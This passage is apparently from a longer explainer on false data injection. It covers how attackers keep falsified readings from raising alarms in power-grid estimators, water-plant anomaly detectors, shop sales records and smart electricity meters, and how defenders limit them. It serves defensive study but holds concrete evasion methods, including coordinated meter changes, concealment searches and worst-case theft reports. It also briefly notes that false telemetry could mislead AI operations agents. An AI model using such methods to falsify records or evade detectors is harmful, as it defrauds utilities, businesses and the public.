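When only the first meter is false, it has the largest residual, and discarding it restores the estimate of 10.0. When two meters are false, the correct one has the largest residual, so the operator responds to the alarm by discarding it and gets an estimate of 11.0. Engineers knew that several bad readings could make a good one look wrong and developed more elaborate methods for such cases. But those methods also start from the residual test, which never raises an alarm when all three meters are false.

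### Why the residual stays the same

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in a whole grid. Their attacker adds a list of changes $a$ to the readings and chooses it so that

$$a = Hc$$

for some $c$. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the state really moved by $c$. The new estimate is

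$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

because $(H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWH$ is the identity matrix. The new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

which is the old one. In the three-meter example, $c$ is 1.

If the honest readings pass the test, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is. A stricter threshold doesn't help here, although it would reduce how much someone could add to a daily count without being detected. Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the false readings match a state the grid could really be in, and the test flags only readings that deviate too far from any possible state. They add that power engineers had long known that residuals can't reveal certain errors. Liu and his co-authors showed how an attacker could construct such errors.

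An attacker who can alter only some of the meters needs a $c$ for which $Hc$ is zero at all the others. Each meter out of reach adds one equation that the $n$ entries of $c$ must satisfy. If the attacker controls $k$ meters, there are $m-k$ such equations. When there are fewer equations than unknowns, a non-zero solution always exists, so an attack is certain to be possible if

$$k > m - n.$$

When three meters measure one quantity, the attacker must control all three. In a real grid, controlling far fewer than all the meters can be enough, because each state variable affects only nearby readings.

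### Four meters out of 1,122

A longer version of the study, by Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), reports simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. In every grid, an attacker who did not aim for a specific error in the estimate needed to alter only four meters. The largest grid has 1,122 meters, and an ordinary computer found the four to alter in about a tenth of a second.

A bus at the end of a single line shows why this number is small. To make the bus appear to use 20 megawatts more, an attacker changes the reading there and the readings at both ends of the line, and makes the neighbouring bus appear to supply the extra 20 megawatts. No other reading depends on that line, so all the equations still balance.

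An attacker needed more meters, typically around ten, to produce a specific error in one chosen state variable. In the largest grid, 27 were enough for any variable if the attacker was willing to alter the others too. Distorting ten chosen variables at once required up to 140 meters.

These attackers could choose their meters, but Liu and colleagues also tested attackers given random sets. With 30% of the meters, an attack of any kind was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only 10% on the 118-bus grid. The formula above guarantees success on the larger grid only with more than about 820 meters. The number of falsified readings is therefore a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because an attack can succeed with four neighbouring meters but may fail with hundreds of scattered ones.

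The attacker must also know $H$. A grid's layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced staff may notice that an estimate looks odd. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg (2010) experimented on state-of-the-art control software, not just simulated equations, using an example network of 27 buses. They warn that existing tests may catch basic attacks but fail against an intelligent attacker.

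### Nonlinear grids and learned detectors

The linear model is an approximation. In a more accurate model, the readings are $h(x) + e$ with a nonlinear function $h$, and false data calculated from the linear model no longer fits exactly. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, describes this as an advantage for the operator that disappears if the attacker knows the estimated state $\hat{x}$. The attacker can then add $h(\hat{x}+c) - h(\hat{x})$ to the readings, which again shifts the estimate by $c$ and leaves the residual unchanged.

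*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the combinations of readings that physics allows as a surface in the space of possible readings. The residual measures the distance from that surface, so moving the readings along the surface doesn't change the residual. Replacing the equations with a neural network trained on past data doesn't solve the problem, because the network also measures distance from a surface, in this case a learned one.

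Xiao and Weng also question how much protection the secrecy of $H$ gives. They trained a neural network on past readings and built in the general form of the power equations, which is the same for every grid. They didn't give it the layout or line data of the particular grid. The network can still generate false readings close to the surface. An ordinary network of this type isn't guaranteed to do so, because it can reproduce genuine readings perfectly and still turn a small change into something physically impossible. The tests used simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, so they don't establish how well the method would work against a real operator, but they give a good reason not to rely on secrecy when an attacker can see past readings.

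Limited write access is probably a more serious obstacle for attackers. Islam and Takiddin (2026) point out in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* that outside attackers can rarely change every channel. An attacker's false readings therefore have to agree with the unaltered ones, and studies that ignore this can exaggerate what an attack can achieve.

A false estimate does not necessarily harm the grid. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) also simulated the control centre's later steps, including the program that plans for breakdowns and the one that decides how much each generator should produce. The attacks in the literature did not easily overload lines in normal operation, because planning for breakdowns leaves a safety margin. Even an attack designed around all these steps could cause overloads only after something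 else had failed. Someone paid according to a logged count does not face this obstacle, because falsifying the count is enough to change the payment.

### Which meters to protect

An operator can secure some meters so that nobody can alter their readings, for example by encrypting the connection. An attack then has to leave those readings unchanged. If $H_P$ contains only the rows of $H$ for the protected meters, the attacker needs

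$$H_P\,c = 0 \quad \text{with} \quad c \neq 0.$$

No such $c$ exists exactly when $H_P$ has rank $n$, which means the protected meters alone determine the whole state. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a basic set of meters is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. The smallest such set has $n$ meters, one for each unknown. For the three meters that measure one quantity, protecting any one of them is enough.

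Dán and Sandberg found that protecting 13 well-chosen meters out of 54 was enough to block these attacks on a 14-bus grid. Protecting a whole substation secures several meters at once, and four well-chosen substations were enough for the same grid. A different set of four also left every unprotected substation next to a protected one, but an attacker could still succeed by altering eight readings at three substations. The 118-bus grid needed 34 protected substations, and attacks remained easy until the protection was almost complete. An operator with money for only half the protection might therefore gain very little.

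One way to spend a small budget is to defend only the most important state variables. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives methods for finding the cheapest set of meters that protects a chosen group of them. Another option is to verify some state variables independently of the ordinary meters.

Even complete protection doesn't expose every false reading, because the test has to allow for measurement errors. Suppose the operator protects the first of the three meters and an attacker adds 0.32 to each of the other two. The estimate rises by 0.21 and the residual norm rises to just under 0.30, so there is no alarm. But the error is now limited, whereas an attacker who controls all three meters can add any amount. Liu and colleagues proved that there is always a limit when the attacker's meters don't allow an exact match, and that it rises in proportion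 to the margin between the residual norm and the threshold. In a simulation with a tenth of the 300-bus grid's meters under attack, the limit for a few state variables was more than four times as high as for 90% of them.

### Client events, server logs and payment records

The online shop also has several records of the same sales. Its customers' browsers send purchase events, its server writes a log, and the bank lists card payments. Suppose the shop also accepts vouchers, which it records in its own ledger, and an employee who earns a bonus on total sales can alter every record except the bank's list. The employee invents 100 voucher purchases.

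| Record | What it counts | Honest day | After falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser events | All purchases | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Server log | All purchases | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Bank's list | Card payments | 900 | 900 |
| Voucher ledger | Voucher payments | 100 | 200 |

The two totals still match, and card and voucher payments still add up to the total. The bank's list is accurate and the employee can't alter it, but it doesn't help here because it doesn't cover vouchers.

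In the grid's terms, the shop has four readings and two unknowns, the number of card purchases and the number of voucher purchases, so it must protect at least two records. The bank's list and the voucher ledger would work, since each gives one of the unknowns. The bank's list and the server log would also work, because subtracting card purchases from the server log's total gives the number of voucher purchases. Browser events and the server log would not be enough, since both count only total purchases.

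The records also have to be separate. If the shop's software creates the voucher ledger from the server log, a single false entry in the log changes both. If a manipulator can write only browser events, the server log will have no matching purchases, which makes the manipulation much easier to detect. But if a fake order sent from a browser is enough to make the server record a sale, the browser events and the server log will agree.

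### Metrics, traces and logs

Computer systems produce a similar set of records. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as requests per minute. A trace follows one request through the programs that handle it, and logs are the messages these programs write. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, proposes checking whether all three agree before relying on them. These agents read telemetry to diagnose faults, and some can then change the system, so false telemetry could lead them to make a harmful change.

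If metrics report 10,000 completed requests but traces and logs contain only 6,000, at least one source is wrong or incomplete. The comparison has to allow for sampling, because many systems keep only some of their traces. It should catch someone who edits one number on a dashboard, as well as many ordinary faults.

Bilal and colleagues caution that correlated sources can agree and still be wrong. This is a serious limitation because the same program often produces the metrics, traces and logs. If that program generates a fake request, it can record it in all three just as it would a real one, so their agreement shows only that the program is consistent. A count from a separate machine that the traffic has to pass through would be better evidence, as long as whoever controls the program doesn't also control that machine.

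### Where business records differ from a grid

Power flows obey physical laws, so unaltered readings must satisfy the equations that describe those flows, apart from small measurement errors. Business records are rarely this consistent, because browsers block some events, customers cancel orders, and payments arrive days after the purchase.

Suppose browser events normally cover 92% of the purchases in a shop's server log, with a day-to-day standard deviation of one percentage point. If the shop raises an alarm when coverage falls more than three standard deviations below normal, it accepts coverage as low as 89%. On a day with 1,000 real purchases and normal coverage, someone who controls only the server log can add about 33 false ones without setting off the alarm.

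In another respect, the shop can be stricter than a grid operator. A meter reports only a total for each moment, whereas purchases have order numbers, so the shop can match them with payments one by one, as in the joins by key that Google uses. It can also wait. Most honest card purchases will have a payment after a week or so, while an invented one never will. (Grid operators can use time as well, for instance by asking whether the readings changed faster than physically plausible.)

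The calculation of how many records to protect doesn't carry over completely either. A grid engineer knows the state variables and can check whether the protected meters determine all of them, but a business keeps adding new ones. If the shop starts selling gift cards, it has a third unknown, and two protected records are no longer enough. The existing checks wouldn't detect this, so for each new way of recording a sale, someone has to ask which protected record would reveal an invented sale.

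## Water-treatment sensors: learned detectors and tests that add up evidence

Power-grid engineers know the equations that connect their readings. Some relations in a water plant are just as simple. For example, a tank's level rises at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. Others are much harder to write down, such as how an acid pump changes the water's acidity after a delay. Researchers have therefore trained software to learn these relations from past readings and tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

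### Two testbeds and a simulated network

Attacking a town's water supply for research would be dangerous, so most experiments use small plants built for the purpose. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), in Singapore, purifies water in six stages with 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025, *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*).

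WADI (Water Distribution), also in Singapore, moves water between tanks that represent reservoirs and consumers. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) uses readings from 82 of WADI's sensors, taken every second over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. It also uses data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, which has a reading every 15 minutes and covers a normal year and 14 attacks.

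In such plants, small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and switch the pumps on and off. They send the readings to a central system, which passes them to the detector. An attacker who gets between a controller and the central system can change the readings on the way.

### Reconstructing the readings

Erba and colleagues attacked a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Like the network that Dong and colleagues used on hotel bookings, it learns from normal data alone and reproduces unusual combinations badly. If sensor $i$ reports $r_i$ and the network outputs $v_i$, the average error over $n$ sensors is

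$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2.$$

The detector raises an alarm when this error, averaged over 45 minutes for BATADAL or one minute for WADI, exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. The averaging is meant to prevent a single odd reading from causing an alarm.

Averaging over sensors makes a single false reading less visible. With 82 sensors, one sensor alone can be wrong by about nine times as much as all of them together before the average reaches the same value. (This ignores the fact that one false reading also disturbs the reconstruction of the others.)

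Even when the attacks were not concealed, the detector flagged only 60% of the attack readings in BATADAL and 68% in WADI, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% in both.

### Hiding an attack with all or some of the sensors

In the experiments, the attacker has already interfered with the plant, for example by switching a pump, and the true readings would give this away. The attacker replaces them in one of three ways:

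- Replay sends readings recorded at the same time of day a few days earlier. It requires no knowledge of the detector.
- Search requires full knowledge of the detector. The attacker's program finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best, and repeats this until the average error is below the threshold.
- A trained network requires only recordings of normal readings. The attacker trains an autoencoder on them, feeds it the true readings during the attack, and forwards its output, which looks more normal.

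The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack readings that it flagged.

| Sensors the attacker can alter | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Trained network | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | Search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
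| Those of one controller | Trained network | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those of one controller, without seeing the rest | Trained network | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who controls every sensor does best by replaying earlier readings, which is also the method that takes the least skill. Replay hardly works on WADI when the attacker has only one controller's sensors, because the old readings don't match the current ones from the other sensors. On BATADAL, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 variables made the attack easier to detect than leaving the readings alone, even though the researchers had picked variables that suited the attacker.

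Being able to alter only some of the sensors hinders an attacker much less if they know the detector. On WADI, Erba and colleagues cut recall to 0.12 by altering only four of the 82 sensors, and altering 15 worked as well as altering all 82. The unaltered sensors protect the plant only to the extent that the detector picks up contradictions between them and the altered ones, and the attacker's search removes exactly those contradictions.

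Keeping the detector secret helps somewhat, but less when the attacker trains a network to forge readings. On BATADAL, such a network cut the detector's recall to 0.22 when the attacker could alter everything, even though it was trained on only 5% of the normal year, or about 18 days. The same forged readings also worked against two detectors that used different kinds of neural network.

These recall figures count individual readings, so they make the attacks look more successful than an operator might find them. A 50-hour attack on BATADAL produces 200 sets of readings. At a recall of 0.14, the detector would still flag 28 of them, and one alarm may be enough to start an investigation. A live test at WADI was more worrying, because the detector caught four of five manipulations when the attacker didn't conceal them and none when the attacker did, whether by search or with a trained network.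 However, the attacker in this test could alter every sensor.

*Assessing Model-Free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022) examines six detectors that learn directly from plant data. It notes that their developers validated them on public datasets with few attacks, so it is unclear how well the detectors resist concealment.

Erba's attacker profits from what happens in the plant and wants every reading to look normal. But an employee of the online shop who falsifies the number of purchases to get a higher bonus needs that number to stay false, and can adjust only the other columns to fit it. The search could presumably do this too, by leaving the purchase count alone and changing visits and basket additions until the error is small enough, but the experiments didn't test it.

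### Protecting one sensor among many

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested two detectors based on graph neural networks under the opposite restriction, in which the attacker can't tamper with the sensor that matters. These detectors learn which sensors are related and predict each sensor's next reading from its own history and that of related sensors. They raise an alarm for a sensor when the prediction error, adjusted for that sensor's usual errors, is larger than any seen in a set of normal data.

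The attack, BETA, can alter five sensors near the protected one, each by at most a tenth of its range. The attacker knows the graph of related sensors but not the detector's internal settings. The attacker sends readings to the detector, records its outputs, and uses them to train a copy. The attacker then uses the copy to find the five most influential neighbours and the most damaging changes.

The researchers measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The score of GDN, the older detector, fell from 0.85 to 0.38 on SWaT and from 0.79 to 0.45 on WADI. The score of the newer one, TopoGDN, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 on SWaT and from 0.90 to 0.56 on WADI. These are large drops given that only five sensors were altered, out of 51 in SWaT and 127 in WADI.

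A crude attack that put random values in five randomly chosen sensors was enough to reduce GDN's F1 score to 0.57 on SWaT and 0.54 on WADI, so much of its weakness has little to do with clever attackers. TopoGDN kept a score of about 0.80 on both. F1 also falls when an attack causes false alarms, so the scores don't measure how many real anomalies BETA hid.

A protected sensor still reports the correct value when its neighbours are attacked, but the prediction it is compared with can be corrupted. Xaviar and Ardakanian's conclusion that protecting the target sensor is useless if its neighbours are open to attack is therefore true of the alarm but too strong as a general statement. If the shop compared the bank's payment count with a forecast based on unprotected web visits, a manipulator could trigger false alarms about honest payments, but the payment count would still be right.

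### Training a detector on simulated attacks

Erba and colleagues argued that their detectors could not be trained on attacks, because the defender has only normal data. A defender can get around this by simulating attacks, as *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) did for medical time series such as the blood glucose of patients with diabetes. A false glucose reading could lead an automated system to recommend too much insulin.

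ROAST first attacks the model that predicts each patient's condition and measures how much harm the attack does. It then trains the anomaly detector only on the patients whose predictions were least affected, using both their normal data and attacked versions of it. The idea is that these patients have more regular data, which gives the detector a clearer picture of what is normal. (The researchers call this outlier exposure, a term from earlier work on showing detectors abnormal examples during training.)

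Compared with training on all patients, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against attackers who didn't know the predicting model and by 3.93% against attackers who did. Precision stayed about the same except for one simple type of detector. Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector exists and doesn't try to lower its anomaly score. The gains therefore apply only to attacks that don't try to evade the detector, and we can't infer from them how ROAST would perform against Erba's search.

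### Guarantees for small distortions

A certified detector has a mathematical guarantee against every attacker, even one who knows everything about the detector, as long as the change to the data stays within a stated size. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a guarantee for anomaly detection.

Their method takes a window of 50 consecutive readings, makes 1,000 copies with random noise added, and calculates an anomaly score for each copy. The verdict depends on the median score. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker changes the window by a total size $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The new median can then be no higher than the original scores' percentile

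$$\bar{p} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and no lower than the percentile $1-\bar{p}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, these are the 69th and 31st percentiles. If the 31st percentile of an anomalous window's scores is still above the alarm threshold, no change of that size can hide the anomaly. Because the method estimates the percentiles from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

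A final step converts $r$ into a distance under dynamic time warping, which lines up two series before comparing them, so a pattern that arrives slightly late counts as almost unchanged. The conversion makes the guaranteed distance smaller. Where readings vary a lot from one moment to the next, the distance can shrink to zero, which leaves the window with no guarantee.

On the NIPS-TS-WATER dataset, the method certified 95–99% of windows, depending on the detector, with an average distance of 0.07 to 0.19. Even a distance of 0.19 guarantees protection against a constant shift of only about 0.027 in one sensor throughout the window, roughly a twentieth of the noise the method adds.

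Liu and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, with a distance of 1.0, which reduced an ordinary detector's F1 score on the water data from 0.52 to 0.24. The certified version scored 0.53 under attack. However, the attack was far outside that detector's average certified distance of 0.07, so a different attack of the same size might succeed.

The certificate guarantees only that small changes to the data will not change the detector's verdict, which may still be wrong. On credit-card data, one detector had certificates for 99.86% of windows but was almost useless, with an F1 score of 0.003.

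The guarantee can even help someone who inflates honest data. If the detector classifies an honest window as normal and certifies that result, every falsification within the certified distance will also pass as normal. The certificate prevents small changes from hiding an existing anomaly or turning an honest window into a false alarm, but it does not limit how much a manipulator can add by making such changes in one window after another.

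### Measuring what an undetected attacker can do

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) measures detectors by that total. The researchers first tested detectors in the usual way, on the SWaT stage that controls acidity. When the water's pH rises above 7.05, a pump adds acid until it falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The researchers faked a high pH reading, made the pump ignore commands to stop, and tried several random attacks, and the better of their detectors caught all of these attacks.

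They did not consider this good evidence, because none of the attacks had adapted to the detector. An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can always stay just below the threshold. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so the rate can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how far an undetected attacker can push the quantity of interest per unit of time. They plot this against the average time between false alarms, because any detector can limit attackers if it raises enough alarms.

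The detector that had caught everything did badly by this measure. When the detector used a simple linear model of the plant, an attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes without raising an alarm. This took over five minutes with a more detailed nonlinear model, but no model prevented it.

The researchers also compared tests with and without memory. A test without memory looks at each residual separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed used such tests. A test with memory also counts small deviations that persist. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score $S$:

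$$S(t+1) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t) + |r(t)| - \text{slack}\bigr).$$

Each period, the test adds the size of the residual to the score and subtracts the slack, but never lets the score fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit, then resets the score to zero. The slack must be larger than the average size of the residuals when there is no attack, or the score would climb anyway. With a slack of 0.5 and a limit of 5, for example, residuals of 2 produce scores of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, so the alarm comes in the fourth period, whereas a test that checks each residual separately against a limit of 3 would never raise an alarm.

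In another part of SWaT, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting that the water was rising more slowly than it was. The inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the attack succeeds if the reported level falls 0.3 metres below the real one. The test without memory could prevent a spill only with a very low threshold, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That figure comes from a single eight-hour run, so it is based on roughly three false alarms. A plant with hundreds of such tests would need a much lower rate.

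Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage in traffic from a large working water facility in the United States and in simulations of a power grid. They also found that modeling two closely related signals together limited the attacker more than modeling them separately, provided the attacker controlled only one of them.

Attackers who controlled a device instead of a sensor had a harder time because they could only influence the reading through the real process, which other events also affected. In the grid simulation, a controller that corrected accumulated errors eventually brought the frequency back to its target, although the temporary deviation could be large.

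### One hundred days of false purchases

Consider how much memory matters for the online shop with 1,000 purchases a day and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the manipulator knows each day's honest count and can set the residual exactly for 100 days. The three tests in the table check only for counts that are too high, and the residuals are in standard deviations.

| Test | Best strategy | Total over 100 days | False purchases |
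|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3 on each day | 3 every day | 300 | 15,000 |
| Cumulative sum, slack 0.5, limit 5 | 5.5 on the first day, then 0.5 a day | 55 | 2,750 |
| Limit of 3 deviations on the 100-day total | Any pattern that adds up to 30 | 30 | 1,500 |

The limit in the last row is 30 because independent daily variations partly cancel out. The total over 100 days without manipulation has a standard deviation $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times that of a single day, and three times 10 is 30.

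The cumulative sum cuts the fraud by more than 80% without causing more false alarms. If the honest counts follow a bell curve, the daily limit causes a false alarm about once in 740 days and the cumulative sum about once in 930. But this cumulative sum adds up signed residuals, so low days offset high ones. The formula above uses absolute values, which average about 0.8 on honest days, so a slack of 0.5 would cause constant false alarms. With a slack of 1 and the same limit of 5, the manipulator could add 105 deviations, or 5,250 purchases, which is still about a third of what the daily limit allows.

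The gap widens over longer periods. After 400 days the three totals would be 1,200, 205 and 60. The manipulator's gain grows in proportion to time under the first two tests, but only with the square root of time when the shop checks the total for the whole period. With that check, however, the shop learns of the fraud late. A manipulator could also add 25 deviations on a single day and pass it, so the shop would still need one of the other tests.

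If a manipulator can't see the honest count and adds a steady 0.1 deviations a day, or 500 purchases in all, the check on the total has about a 2% chance of triggering an alarm. Adding the full 1,500 this way would raise that chance to 50%.

The calculation assumes a fixed, correct baseline and independent noise, and the tests that accumulate evidence depend most on these assumptions. Suppose honest sales average 1,015 a day, so the baseline is 0.3 standard deviations too low. The tests can't distinguish the 15 extra real purchases a day from 15 false ones. The daily limit then causes a false alarm about once every 290 days, the cumulative sum causes one about every 100 days, and the check on the 100-day total causes one half the time.

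Noise that carries over from one day to the next has a similar effect. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the honest 100-day total varies about 1.7 times as much. To keep the same false-alarm rate, the shop would have to raise the limit from 30 to about 52, which gives the manipulator 2,600 purchases.

If the baseline adjusts to the reported counts, it absorbs the fraud and the residuals shrink, so even an exact sum of the residuals underestimates what the manipulator has added. None of these tests limits a falsification that leaves the residual unchanged, as the coordinated attack on grid meters does.

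## Electricity meters and streaming royalties: fraud by people paid on the count

An electricity customer can lower their bill by making the meter report less consumption, and a musician can raise their royalties by inflating the number of plays that a streaming service logs. The largest undetected deviation in these cases is a sum of money, whereas researchers at water plants measured it in pH or metres.

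### The lowest bill that raises no alarm

A smart meter typically records consumption every 15 minutes and sends the readings to the utility several times a day. The device is cheap and has to last for decades in a place the utility can't guard. *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks* (Mashima and Cárdenas, 2012) cites an FBI bulletin warning that people with only moderate computer skills and cheap tools could reprogram such meters. According to the bulletin, hacked meters cost one American utility hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Tougher hardware might add only a few dollars to the price of a meter, but utilities buy millions of meters and did not think it worth the cost.

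If $Y_i$ is the real consumption in interval $i$ and $\hat{Y}_i$ the reported consumption, a customer on a flat tariff steals electricity whenever

$$\sum_i \hat{Y}_i < \sum_i Y_i.$$

The thief can choose each reading freely as long as the total is less than the electricity used. This control is new, because holding a magnet against an old mechanical meter doesn't let a thief set individual readings.

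Earlier researchers had tested theft detectors on example attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Mashima and Cárdenas instead set each detector's threshold to give a tolerable false-alarm rate, then calculate which meter report would let a thief steal the most electricity without raising an alarm. The best detector is the one that allows the smallest loss in this worst case.

Mashima and Cárdenas test detectors against a thief who knows the detector's method and settings and has the meter's full history. Few real thieves know that much, and they expect the detectors to do much better against ordinary ones. They chose this test to avoid overstating how well a detector works.

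### What five detectors leave to the thief

The data covered 108 homes and businesses over six months. Each detector learned from four weeks of a customer's readings and checked the next day's. The four-week window then moved forward by one day, and repeating this gave 2,808 tests. The average customer paid about $1.26 a day.

| Detector | What it checks | False-alarm rate | Loss per customer per day | Revenue lost |
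|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA-GLR | Average forecast error over the day | 4.2% | $0.475 | 38% |
| Average | Average consumption over the day | 5.0% | $0.55 | 43% |
| CUSUM | Accumulated shortfalls | 4.9% | $0.775 | 62% |
| EWMA | Moving average that favours recent readings | 4.7% | $0.852 | 68% |
| LOF | Similarity of the day's pattern to earlier days | 5.2% | $0.975 | 77% |

The simple average detector raises an alarm when a day's average consumption is below the lowest daily average in its history. The thief's best response is to report exactly that lowest average in every interval. Anyone who saw the resulting flat line would find it absurd, but the detector checks only the average.

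ARMA-GLR forecasts each reading from earlier readings and earlier forecast errors. It then averages the day's errors to get $\bar{\varepsilon}$ and raises an alarm when $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is negative and $\bar{\varepsilon}^2 > \tau$. The thief therefore reports the forecast minus $\sqrt{\tau}$ every time. If the forecast is 100 watt-hours and $\sqrt{\tau}$ is 10, the thief reports 90. The next forecast is based partly on that 90, so it will probably be lower too.

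The cumulative sum (CUSUM) does surprisingly badly here, given how well it limited attackers in the water plant. Mashima and Cárdenas explain that they had to set very high thresholds to avoid false alarms. The slack also has to be large because household consumption varies so much. If a home uses 100 watt-hours per interval on average, but a typical reading is 60 above or below that, the slack has to be more than 60. A thief can then report 40 in every interval without the score ever rising above zero.

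The local outlier factor (LOF) uses the most detail, comparing all of a day's readings with those of earlier days, yet it allows the largest loss. The thief picks the cheapest past day that the detector accepts and subtracts a constant from every reading. Mashima and Cárdenas could not prove that this is the best attack on LOF, so the worst-case loss may be higher than 77%.

Even the best detector in the table lets a thief leave more than a third of the bill unpaid. Its 5% false-alarm rate would also give a utility with a million customers 50,000 false alarms a day. Mashima and Cárdenas suggest concentrating on the largest customers, which makes sense financially because an average customer who stole all their electricity would cost the utility only about $460 a year. Losses of hundreds of millions of dollars therefore probably involve many large businesses.

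Adding a second check to ARMA-GLR helped only until the thief adapted. A thief who always reports the forecast minus the same amount produces nearly constant forecast errors $e_i$, and the Durbin–Watson statistic can detect this:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{i=2}^{N}(e_i - e_{i-1})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2}.$$

The statistic is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and close to 0 when they are all alike. An alarm set to trigger below about 1 caught every one of the original attacks. But the thief can evade it by reporting the exact forecast in one interval and subtracting twice as much in the next. The statistic is then about 2, and the thief steals almost the same amount.

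The detectors are also retrained on recent readings, so a thief can poison the baseline. When Mashima and Cárdenas added each day's undetected false report to the training data, losses rose for every detector except LOF. They rose much more for ARMA-GLR than for the simple average, probably because ARMA-GLR learns trends and came to classify falling consumption as normal.

A straight line fitted to the training data exposed most of these attacks, because the false readings fell steadily. In the exceptions, the readings dropped to zero and stayed there, a pattern many utilities already flag. A thief could lower the readings more slowly, but would steal less in the meantime.

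### The meter at the transformer

Honest customers also use less electricity when they insulate a house or buy a more efficient fridge, and a detector that uses only the household's readings can't distinguish this from theft. A balance meter can help by measuring the electricity supplied to a group of customers, for example at the transformer that serves their street. The utility compares this figure with the sum of the customers' own meter readings.

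Suppose ten households each use 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a day and the wires lose 2 to 4 kWh, usually 3. The transformer meter will then read about 103 kWh.

| Situation | Transformer meter | Sum of household meters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest day | 103 | 100 | 3 |
| One household really uses 4 fewer | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| One household reports 6 too few | 103 | 94 | 9 |
| One household reports 6 too few and adds 6 to a neighbour's meter | 103 | 100 | 3 |
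| Someone taps the line and takes 6 | 109 | 100 | 9 |

The balance meter separates real savings from false readings, and it also shows when people bypass the household meters and connect directly to the line. But a gap of 9 kWh doesn't identify the thief. In terms of the power-grid calculation, the balance meter adds one equation for ten unknowns. One household may have taken 6 kWh, six may have taken 1 kWh each, or the thief may not be a customer at all.

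Smaller groups give better protection, but the utility has to buy and maintain more meters. If the utility accepts any gap up to 4 kWh, a household can steal about 1 kWh on a typical day, or a tenth of its consumption. In a group of 50 households with losses of 10 to 20 kWh, it could steal about 5 kWh, or half of its consumption.

A thief who can also reprogram a neighbour's meter can close the gap between electricity supplied and electricity metered by adding the stolen amount to the neighbour's reading. The neighbour's bill then rises, so someone the thief doesn't control has evidence of the theft and may complain.

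A utility needs other evidence to find the household responsible. Mashima and Cárdenas treat an anomaly as an indication of theft, not proof, and recommend combining it with balance meters, tamper alarms and inspections. They also found that false readings tended to follow a different pattern from other customers' readings, which could help an inspector decide which of the ten houses to visit first.

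### Later tests of theft detectors

Other researchers have continued to test detectors against calculated attacks. *Evaluating Detectors on Optimal Attack Vectors That Enable Electricity Theft* (2018) extends the approach to fraud involving small generators, using solar, wind and household consumption data. A household that sells solar power gains by over-reporting it, so a detector that looks only for low readings would miss that fraud.

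Many studies still use easier tests, however. In *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin criticise earlier researchers for testing their detectors on a single type of attack, which they consider unrealistic.

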